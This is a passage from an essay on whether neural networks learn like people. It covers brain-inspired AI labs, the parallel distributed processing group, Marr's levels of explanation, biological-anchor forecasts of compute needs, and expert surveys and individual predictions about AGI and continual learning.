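Flapping Airplanes, a new AI laboratory, opened in January 2026 with $180 million from investors including GV, Sequoia and Index Ventures. Its founders want models that learn from far less data. They argue that people need only a tiny fraction of the text that frontier models do, so better learning methods must exist. They don't propose to copy the brain, and the laboratory's name reflects this, since a flapping aeroplane would be neither a bird nor a conventional aircraft. They describe the brain as a lower bound on what machines might achieve.

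A month earlier, Unconventional AI, founded by the chip and software entrepreneur Naveen Rao, had raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Rao also cites the brain, but for its low energy use, which he thinks shows that a very different kind of computer could run AI on far less power than today's chips.

Both companies use the brain as proof that something is possible, which is a sounder argument than Rosenblatt's claim of resemblance. But the argument is less useful to investors than it seems, because they can't learn from it which method to try or how long the search will take, and the size of the gap depends on what we count. Both companies raised these sums before publishing a result that could test their central claim.

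The Thousand Brains Project makes a much more specific claim with much less money. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta to study the cortex, thinks the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects through movement. The project became an independent non-profit in 2025, with funding that included a Gates Foundation grant of about $2.7 million. Its system, Monty, moves a simulated sensor over household objects and stores what it finds at each location, using a rule similar to Hebb's. In a 2025 paper, the team reported that Monty learned new objects quickly, without losing the old ones, and with much less computation than standard networks. The team ran these comparisons itself, and recognising household objects is a much narrower ability than general intelligence. But other researchers can check the claim, and can remove the columns' separate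 models to see whether they matter.

### A loose analogy that paid off

The best defence of such comparisons is the work of the parallel distributed processing group, the psychologists and computer scientists around Rumelhart and McClelland, whom Hinton joined in the early 1980s. According to Stanford HAI, the Office of Naval Research, which had backed Rosenblatt, and the National Science Foundation paid the group to model human thinking. McClelland says he "was never thinking about building an AI".

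They took very little from the brain, but they reasoned carefully from it. One argument, from the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, concerned speed. A nerve cell needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second:

500 milliseconds / 5 milliseconds = 100 steps

No known program could recognise an object in 100 steps taken one after another. The brain must therefore do many things at once, and a model of thinking should do the same.

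Rumelhart and McClelland's early model of reading explained why people recognise a letter faster in a word than in a random string by letting letters and words influence each other. Suppose a reader sees "WOR" followed by a smudged letter that could be K or R. In the model, the three clear letters activate the unit for "work", which sends activity back to K. No word supports R, so the model identifies the letter as K. Rumelhart and McClelland found that the model behaved similarly to people in experiments.

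Children who have been saying "came" sometimes start to say "comed" before they return to "came", and many psychologists explained this by saying that the children had discovered a rule. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland reported that a network with no explicit rules went through the same stages. It first learned ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then 410 others, mostly regular. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that its mistakes came from this sudden change in the list, which no child experiences. In 1992 Gary Marcus and colleagues, including Pinker, examined more than 11,000 irregular past tenses spoken by 83 children. Typically, only about 2.5% of a child's irregular past tenses were errors like "comed", and a sudden increase in regular verbs did not explain when the errors began.

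So children probably don't come to make these errors the way the network did. But the network was specific enough for critics to show where it went wrong, and researchers knew more about children's speech afterwards. The group's demonstrations of backpropagation had far larger consequences, though these took about 25 years to appear and required much faster computers.

This example warrants caution for two reasons. First, Jordan argues that engineers could have discovered the value of parallel processing and layers without thinking about brains, and that some did. Second, the group is famous because its work succeeded. Its three leaders shared a 2024 Golden Goose Award, a prize for research whose benefits nobody foresaw, while brain analogies that led nowhere receive no such recognition. To estimate how often a loose analogy proves useful, we would have to count the failures too.

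### Money, recruits and readers

The effect on funding is the easiest to document. Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a government body had to publicise its good work, "leading then to more support". But the publicity can't have won the first grant, because the Office had been paying Rosenblatt since July 1957, a year before the press conference. Markram's promise did come before the European money, but the Commission may have cared as much about new computers and medicine as about the promise.

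The evidence on whether the comparison with the brain drew researchers to neural networks is mostly recollection. Jordan remembers that early researchers wanted to stay "pure" and brain-like to find new styles of thinking. His account suggests that the comparison attracted people who might not have joined an ordinary branch of statistics, and that it narrowed what they were willing to try.

Old newspapers don't show what the public believed. Some readers in 1958 must have expected a conscious machine, and others may have read the same headline as a joke. There is better evidence that the press coverage harmed scientists' trust, because Rosenblatt listed it among the reasons colleagues reacted badly to his work.

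It is much harder to tell from documents whether brain language changed the science. Attention is a rare case in which somebody recorded the order of events, and the mechanism came before the word. The origin of dropout is harder to settle. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) lists it among the ideas inspired by the brain, because nerve cells are naturally unreliable. Hinton, one of its inventors, has said that he thought of it at his bank, where the tellers kept changing places. He guessed that this made it harder for them to conspire in a fraud. He and his co-authors also compared the method to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together. All of these ideas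 may have contributed to dropout, or people may have thought of some of them only afterwards.

In a later article, Olazaran argued that the victory of symbolic AI did much to shape the official story of the perceptron, in which critics had shown that neural networks must be abandoned. He also argued that people rewrote this story when neural networks revived.

Experiments could test the effect of brain language better than the archives can. Researchers could give reviewers the same proposal with and without its references to the brain and compare the scores. They could also describe an unfamiliar network to two groups of students, using "neurons" and "memory" for one and "units" and "stored values" for the other, and ask both what they would try next. If the groups proposed different experiments, the words would have affected the science, and running those experiments could show which group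 had the better ideas.

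## Whether the question can be judged without understanding the brain

Even if we describe a neural network without terms borrowed from neuroscience, we can still ask how closely its learning resembles ours. Some researchers think nobody can answer this until neuroscience explains how people learn. Whether they are right depends on which aspects of learning we compare.

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information, using a cash register as one example. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds prices, because that is how shops arrive at what a customer owes. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementational level covers the physical parts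 that perform those steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

A child with a pencil can follow the same steps as a mechanical cash register without any toothed wheels. We can also learn about the steps without examining the parts. For example, someone who says that 27 + 15 is 32 is probably adding each column separately and forgetting to carry.

If a person and a machine achieve the same results, they match at the computational level. Their behaviour while learning is evidence about the algorithm each uses. To show that they share a mechanism, a researcher would also have to study the implementation and find the machine's learning rule at work in the brain's synapses.

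### What a judge would need to know

We need only a test and some human scores to compare a machine's results with people's, but choosing the test is harder. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, argues that people who don't understand a thing won't measure it well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine as capable as a person in every area.) If we have no theory of human intelligence, our tests may omit an ability that nobody has noticed, and a machine could pass them all without having it.

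History gives some support to the view that the question can be judged without understanding the brain. Henry Molaison's progress at mirror tracing, which he couldn't remember practising, helped to persuade psychologists to test memory for skills separately from memory for events. Brain surgery had exposed the difference, but the evidence for it was still his tracing scores. People have found most of the gaps in tests of machines more simply, by noticing something that people do easily and machines can't. An employer could also test a machine without a list of abilities, by giving it an ordinary job for a year and seeing what went wrong. Such a trial could still miss something, as it could with a person.

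Comparing the behaviour of networks and people requires measurements of human learners, and many of these haven't been made yet. Nobody has checked whether people briefly forget an old skill while learning a new one, as networks do, or whether players of the ARC games remember the rules a week later. Psychologists could run both experiments now, without a theory of the cortex.

The sceptics are mostly right about mechanism. But it is easier to show that two mechanisms differ than that they are the same, because one well-established difference is enough. A model that learns a game in context keeps its weights fixed, while a person learning the same game probably changes some synapses. Researchers can therefore already say with fair confidence that such a model doesn't learn by the same mechanism as a person. Nobody knows how much this difference matters, or how long it would take to build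 a machine that shares the human mechanism.

### Birds and aircraft

The builders of early aircraft studied birds, although engineers often point out, correctly, that the finished machines were not copies of them. In the 1880s Otto Lilienthal studied storks and measured the lift that curved wings produce, and he later flew gliders with such wings. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wrights' aircraft kept its balance in a similar way. Orville Wright recalled long afterwards that he and his brother had usually worked out a principle first and then watched birds to see whether they used it. Similarly, neuroscientists made more sense of dopamine once they knew a formula from machine learning.

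The Wrights could not get the numbers they needed by watching birds. Engineers calculated lift as

lift = k × wing area × speed² × a number that depends on the wing's shape

The accepted value of k, the constant in the equation for lift, was 0.005 with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider lifted much less than they expected. They worked out from their own measurements that k was about 0.0033, so a wing produced only two-thirds of the lift that the old figure implied. They also tested model wings of many shapes in a wind tunnel. Marr used flight to make a similar point about the brain. He thought nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, and that the shape of feathers makes sense once we know some aerodynamics.

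The history of flight supports the view that engineers can match a result without knowing how an animal achieves it. It is less helpful about learning, because the Wrights had a theory of lift that applied to any wing, which they could correct with a wind tunnel, and nobody has an equivalent theory of how little data a learner needs to acquire a given skill. Scaling laws describe how particular kinds of network have performed, not how well the best possible learner would do.

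The goals also differ. Airliners are built to carry passengers, so it doesn't matter that they can't land on a branch. But if the goal is to learn to drive from 20 hours of lessons and an ordinary childhood, a car that needs millions of hours on the road hasn't reached it, however safely it drives.

### The brain as proof that it can be done

The brain shows that a physical system running on 20 watts can learn a language from a few hundred million words or fewer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accepts that this makes it a good bet that people will eventually build a general intelligence, but denies that it helps predict when. People had watched birds fly for thousands of years, but couldn't fly an aircraft themselves until 1903. Wilbur Wright later said that in 1901, two years before they succeeded, he had told his brother it would take another fifty years.

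A baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, so human learning doesn't prove that a network with random starting weights could learn as efficiently.

The brain also doesn't set a minimum for computing power. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a sceptic points out that we have only one example of general intelligence and suggests that a machine might have to simulate the brain down to its chemical signals. Yudkowsky replies that a chip can carry out about a billion sequential steps per second, while a typical nerve cell can fire at most about 200 times. A fast machine that works in sequence can imitate a slow one that does many things at once, but the reverse is not generally true. He concludes that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. The argument is sound on computing power, but it doesn't show what the designer would have to build.

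### Dating human-level AI from the size of the brain

People have tried to predict when machines will match the brain by estimating how much it computes, without knowing how it learns. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used what was known about the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and predicted human-level AI around the same time. Supercomputers were that fast by 2010, but human-level AI had not been built.

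Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, commissioned more careful estimates. In 2020 its researcher Joseph Carlsmith published a report on the brain's computing power. One of his methods was to count signals arriving at synapses. With illustrative values from within his ranges, the calculation is

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal a second × 10 operations per signal = 10¹⁵ operations a second

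The brain may have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each may receive 0.1 to 2 signals a second, and a computer may need 1 to 100 operations (additions or multiplications) to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

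His colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when we would have transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then how soon somebody could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated the brain as a "proof of concept". If a certain amount of computation was enough to train a brain, perhaps a similar amount could train a machine. There are several ways to count the computation that trained a brain, and she called them anchors.

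The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which counts what a brain does from birth to the age of about 32:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary. Her reasons were that existing models already needed far more data than a person, that babies probably start with useful priors, and that manufactured things tend to cost thousands of times more to make than their natural counterparts. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, had taken about 10²³ operations to train and had not transformed the economy, so she ruled out anything below that and gave less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷. This moved her middle estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

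We can check the original 10²⁴ against a more recent model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so for the largest Llama 3.1 it took about

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The model used 36 times as much computation as the brain's total, on Carlsmith's central figure, and about 75,000 times as many words as a person. The ratios differ because, on these figures, the brain does over a thousand times as much computation per word as the model, although much of that goes to seeing, moving and its other activities. People therefore seem far more efficient than machines in their use of data, but only modestly more efficient in their use of computation.

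Cotra's other anchors are much larger. Three assume a network about as large as a brain, trained by ordinary methods, but differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the learner has to act before anyone can tell how well it did.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Middle estimate of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to the age of 32, adjusted | 10²⁸ |
| Network, short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
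| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ |
| Network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first nerve cells | 10⁴¹ |

The largest estimate is ten trillion times the smallest. Cotra put most weight on the three network anchors and said she was most uncertain about the horizon. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, her combined estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

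Yudkowsky's objection applies to both Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts. The date when advanced AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Only the growth of computing power can be read off a graph, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

Defenders of the method replied that the anchors are better read as upper limits, because if present methods would work with enough computation, new ideas can only bring the date forward. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that present methods would work at some scale, which people who think machines lack something basic deny.

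### How the estimates have fared

Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. She had come close on spending and the price of computing but was far too low on algorithms. She had expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure was about 200%, according to Epoch AI's data. Her main source was a single paper on image recognition, and she had said this was the part she had researched least.

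Through this and smaller errors, she had assumed that effective computation, which allows for better methods as well as more chips, grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. A ten-billionfold increase takes 18 years at the assumed rate and just under 10 at the actual one. Replacing the old assumptions with the measured rates in a later version of the model moved its central date to 2030.

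Alexander thinks the method has done rather well. Progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra bet it would be, and the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened. Alexander adds that Cotra's strangest anchors hardly matter, since the highest and lowest cancel out and the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

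*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that averaging several guesses doesn't help if the person guessing doesn't understand the subject. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from tiny worms called nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how people came to be intelligent. The reply also argues that something fundamental has changed, because much recent progress came from letting models do more computation while they answer, which Cotra's model didn't include. A commenter responds that this soon becomes expensive and matters less than the growth in training.

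The worm objection is a strong reason to distrust the evolution anchor, but it gives little reason to reject the network anchors, which don't rely on the evolution anchor. The larger difficulty is that nobody has yet tested any of the anchors. Since 2020 we have learned how fast computation grew, but we can't check how much a transformative system needs until somebody builds one. Such a system might also change the economy without learning as humans do.

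### One gap, opposite conclusions

Machines may not have a long way to go even if they need far more data than people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain learns from data far more efficiently than current neural networks do. He expects someone to find a much better algorithm, and thinks it may need surprisingly little hardware.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the brain's computation as an upper limit and revises Carlsmith's synapse count downwards. He also estimates that an adult brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information. He concludes that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level mind at human speed.

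In an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes supposed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike that of deep networks. A machine with that algorithm should need about as little data as a person. Cotra had multiplied the lifetime anchor by 1,000 partly because current models need so much data, and that reason would no longer apply. Training might then take closer to 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of what Llama 3.1 took. Cotra had doubted such low figures partly because companies could already afford that much computation and had produced nothing transformative, but they couldn't have run an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

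Bouchard starts from a similar gap but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Before AlphaStar could practise against itself, it learned from 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each is about 18 years of continuous play. Bouchard lists six unsolved problems, including data efficiency, continual learning and reliability. Because solving all six soon seems unlikely, Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and thinks it hopeless to guess beyond that.

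Bouchard also says language models have made no progress on any of the six. That goes too far, given how quickly networks now learn new words and how few actions GPT-6 Astra needed in the ARC games. The claim is easier to defend for continual learning.

Others think nothing major is missing. They attribute most of the gap between people and machines to people's prior knowledge, to companies' use of small networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and to kinds of planning that nobody has yet fully applied to language models. They think machines could close the gap by using more computation than they do today, whereas Byrnes expects them to need much less.

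Byrnes and Bouchard agree that something important is missing but disagree about how much that should worry us about AI in the near future. The gap alone can't settle their disagreement. Suppose we start by giving three views equal chances, and that a gap this large would be certain if machines lack a much better method but only 50% likely if they lack nothing major.

| View | Chance before | Chance after seeing the gap |
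|---|---|---|
| A much better method exists, and somebody will find it soon | 33% | 40% |
| A much better method exists, but finding it will take decades | 33% | 40% |
| Nothing major is missing | 33% | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Seeing the gap makes it more likely that something is missing, but leaves "soon" and "decades" equally likely. To judge which is more likely, we would need evidence about the search for a better method, such as how quickly new methods reduce the data networks need. Each year that many well-funded researchers search without finding one is also weak evidence against "soon".

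### Arguing from machines to people

Neural networks might help explain how people learn, even if neuroscientists can't yet do so. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) asks what we could learn about people from the success of neural networks if they turned out to be good models of human learning. He focuses on associationism, the old view that people and animals learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. The usual example is Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food when they heard a signal.

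Rothschild argues that very different AI systems all learn by correcting their errors in small steps, and differ mainly in where the right answers come from. For a language model, the text supplies them. For an image generator, engineers add random noise to pictures, and the program learns to predict the noise. Game-playing programs use their own later predictions, as in temporal-difference learning. Engineers had to find a way to turn each problem into one that a network could learn from corrections, and this doesn't always work. Rothschild notes that today's networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations of moving objects, even with plenty of data.

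Critics used to say that a process as simple as making small corrections of error could never produce human abilities. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks that argument has collapsed, and he is largely right, because networks trained this way can now reason and hold a conversation. The brain, for its part, shows that efficient learning is possible. But neither fact shows that brains and networks learn in the same way.

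He acknowledges that we lack a well-developed theory of how people learn, and that developmental psychologists and neuroscientists will have to establish whether the machines are good models of it. The networks also depend on elaborate designs that no associationist imagined. Their success doesn't show that babies start with a blank mind, because a general learning process can work on inborn structure. And how a model reasons through a problem may be nothing like the slow training that gave it that ability.

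The machines must also do all this with only as many words as a child hears, and none has yet. The small models in the BabyLM challenge have come closest.

Rothschild places his argument at Marr's computational level, so that it doesn't depend on whether the brain uses backpropagation. But "gradual" and "driven by error" describe the steps a learner takes. Those steps belong to the algorithmic level, where experiments on brains can count against his account. The behavior of dopamine cells roughly fits that account, but the behavior of hippocampal cells that acquire a place field in a single lap does not.

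## Forecasts and surveys, and how earlier ones turned out

In 2016, researchers forecast human-level AI and some smaller steps, including several about how little practice a machine would need. Enough time has passed to check the forecasts of smaller steps, but nobody can score the forecasts of human-level AI until it exists.

### Learning from little data

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and others ran the 2016 survey for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sets out the wording. Most of the tasks were about results, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant. The five below limited what the machine could learn from. The dates are the combined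 forecasts in the survey's main paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Task | Date for a 50% chance | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat human novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | Early 2023 | Nobody seems to have shown it |
| Recognise a new object from one labelled picture as well as a person can | Late 2025 | Probably met, but hard to verify |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after 10 minutes | Late 2028 | Met for one family of simple games |
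| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document as well as a team of experts | Early 2033 | Partial success in 2024 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | Early 2034 | Not met |

The Atari question is almost purely about sample efficiency, because the machine must start with no knowledge of the particular game. DeepMind's 2015 agent needed hundreds of hours of play. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 beat the human reference score on most of its games, but it still needed about two hours for each, six times the 20-minute limit. However, the reference score came from a professional games tester, who is harder to beat than a novice. An agent might pass today if somebody ran the test. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the question again in 2023, and respondents still expected the task to become feasible within ten years (*Thousands of AI Authors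 on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The 2016 respondents made the opposite mistake about a similar task, beating professional testers at every Atari game with no limit on practice. The median answer to the AI Impacts question gave this a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 had beaten the human scores on all 57 of the usual games, and Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this was probably enough to settle the question. DeepMind researchers later reported that Agent57 had needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience, or about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, about a million times less. Mastery of every game came before quick learning, the reverse of the order researchers had expected.

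GPT-6 Astra has come closest to playing a random game after ten minutes of play. The question lets a machine train on other games beforehand, as most adults have. Astra outperformed people on the ARC games, where a typical human attempt takes less than ten minutes, but those games are small puzzles, and the question covers any computer game, including difficult ones.

AI Impacts estimated that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life and that DeepMind's AlphaGo had played 100 million against itself. In 2019 a program called KataGo became stronger than any human player after about 4.2 million games, which is still about 84 times Lee's total.

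The translation task has produced an unusually direct comparison, because a person and a model learned from the same material. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did, but it did worse than the person when translating from Kalamang. The comparison included only one human learner, and matching a beginner is much easier than matching a team of experts.

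Recognising an object from one picture is harder to judge. By 2023 a program built on Meta's Segment Anything model could find a particular object in new photographs after seeing one picture of it with its outline marked. But such models have trained on so many images that few objects are new to them.

### How good the forecasts were overall

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He judged that 10 had happened by February 2023, when the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average over all the tasks of

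(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.49 if the thing happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27.

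The experts' 2016 predictions were fairly good on average, with errors in both directions. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. He admits that his verdicts are partly subjective. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted only two of the 2016 milestones as met by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about four. Chance could explain a difference of that size.

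### What the date 2042 measures

In the latest of these surveys, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one.

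The definition doesn't cover how a machine learns. A machine could meet it despite needing 100,000 times as much text as a person, as long as it did every task better and for less money. The definition would exclude a machine that couldn't repair a roof, even if it had learned to talk from only as many words as a child hears.

The date also depends heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do all occupations, instead of all tasks, gave 2098. That is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. They suggest that people may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario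 Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the same mistake when it describes the estimate for occupations as one that requires economic deployment.

Forecasts also differ with the form of the answer. In 2023, researchers who named the year when they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This affects questions about learning too, since Levermore found that forecasts for the task of playing a random game were later with fixed years.

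A survey's forecast depends partly on how the answers are combined. The plain median year for a 50% chance of AI beating testers at all Atari games was 2026, but the method used in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave late 2033. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of one year. Its example is a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that machines could do all tasks or occupations.

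Critics also worry about who replies. About 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this probably causes little bias, because the invitations are vague about the subject, the group pays people to take part, and 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 finished the survey. These are good reasons to doubt that only people with strong opinions take part, but they are less help with gaps in the invitation list, which comes from authors at six publication venues. Portfolio reports that the list probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

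People who work at AI companies may expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's staff have seen more of the technology than most people, but they also have more reason to believe in it.

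### When neuroscientists expect to copy a brain

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* They found 33 through a list of experts on the physical traces of memory and 279 through the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the people they reached in the first group replied, and only 7% in the second.

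Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells and in the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. This is a majority, but well short of the "clear consensus" that a 2016 review announced. Most respondents also thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would require at least some information about individual molecules. Both answers can be right, because a synapse's strength depends on the molecules in it. Only 45.6% agreed that a perfect snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, would be enough to read out a particular memory, and 32.1% disagreed.

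The researchers then asked when somebody would build a whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain that works like the original. The median answers were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

The 2125 date is for brain emulation, which is a different project from building a machine that learns as people do. An emulation's builders have to record one individual's brain in whatever detail turns out to matter, and then run the copy. A machine that learns as people do would not need a copy of anyone's memories. Its designers might take a learning rule from experiments on mice, or find one by trial and error on a computer, decades before anyone can scan a human brain in enough detail.

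An emulation wouldn't need a theory of learning either. A copy that included every synapse and the local rules by which each one changes would go on learning as the original person did, even if nobody could explain how those changes produce a skill. The median of 2125 is similar to Jordan's estimate of "decades or even hundreds of years", but his was for understanding the brain's principles.

### People who have put a date on learning

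Predictions about learning itself have come more from individual researchers than from surveys. Most of the recent ones come from interviews, several of them with Dwarkesh Patel.

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will build AI systems around language models | Due in January 2030 |
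| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any office job as easily and quickly as a person | Due in 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | Due around 2035 |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Due between 2030 and 2045 |
| Sholto Douglas, late 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met so far |
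| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning in a year or two | Due by February 2028 |

LeCun argued in 2022 that a model could not learn from text what happens when you push a table, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. His later prediction rests on broader complaints that language models understand the physical world badly, have no lasting memory, and are weak at reasoning and planning. He also co-wrote the 2026 blueprint that described fully autonomous learners as "probably decades away".

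In 2025 Patel worried that a user can't coach a model the way an employer coaches a new employee. He compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play from such notes. The comparison fits skills better than facts, which a model can look up.

Karpathy thought it would take about ten years to fix several faults, including the lack of continual learning. He said he based this estimate partly on 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out, so it is more a guess from experience than a calculation.

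Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, says models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models resemble the first.

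Sutskever also argues against explaining the human advantage by evolution. Evolution might have given us strong priors for seeing and walking, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This suggests that people have a better general way of learning. The argument has some force, but people invented these skills and kept the versions that other people could learn. Programming languages, for instance, use words and layouts that suit human readers. Our older priors may therefore help with these skills more than he allows.

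In September 2025, Sutton objected to the whole approach. He told Patel that a language model learns to imitate what people write and has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens in the world can show it that it was wrong. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions, with no separate training phase. His claim is about methods and includes no date that could be checked.

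On the other side, the news site Transformer quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning was easier than it seemed. In February 2026 he argued to Patel that broad training and very long inputs could achieve most of what continual learning would. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and expects companies that simply keep scaling their systems to end up with something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

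Douglas, who works at Anthropic, made the prediction with the earliest deadline. He didn't say what would count as "satisfying". The models that companies sell still have fixed weights during use. Unless that changes by the end of December, his prediction will have been wrong on any strict reading. If better notes and longer inputs count, he can claim to have been partly right.

Nearly all of these forecasters have a stake in the answer, so their reasons deserve more weight than the dates they predict. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells language models, while Sutskever and LeCun run companies whose investors are betting that something else is needed.

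The publication Cybernews polled a larger group, 103 AI researchers, in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, and 19.4% thought present methods were enough. Even if the researchers were a random sample, which is doubtful, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed.

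### Too slow about results

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political and economic events. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The report defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Another of the Institute's 2026 reports says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

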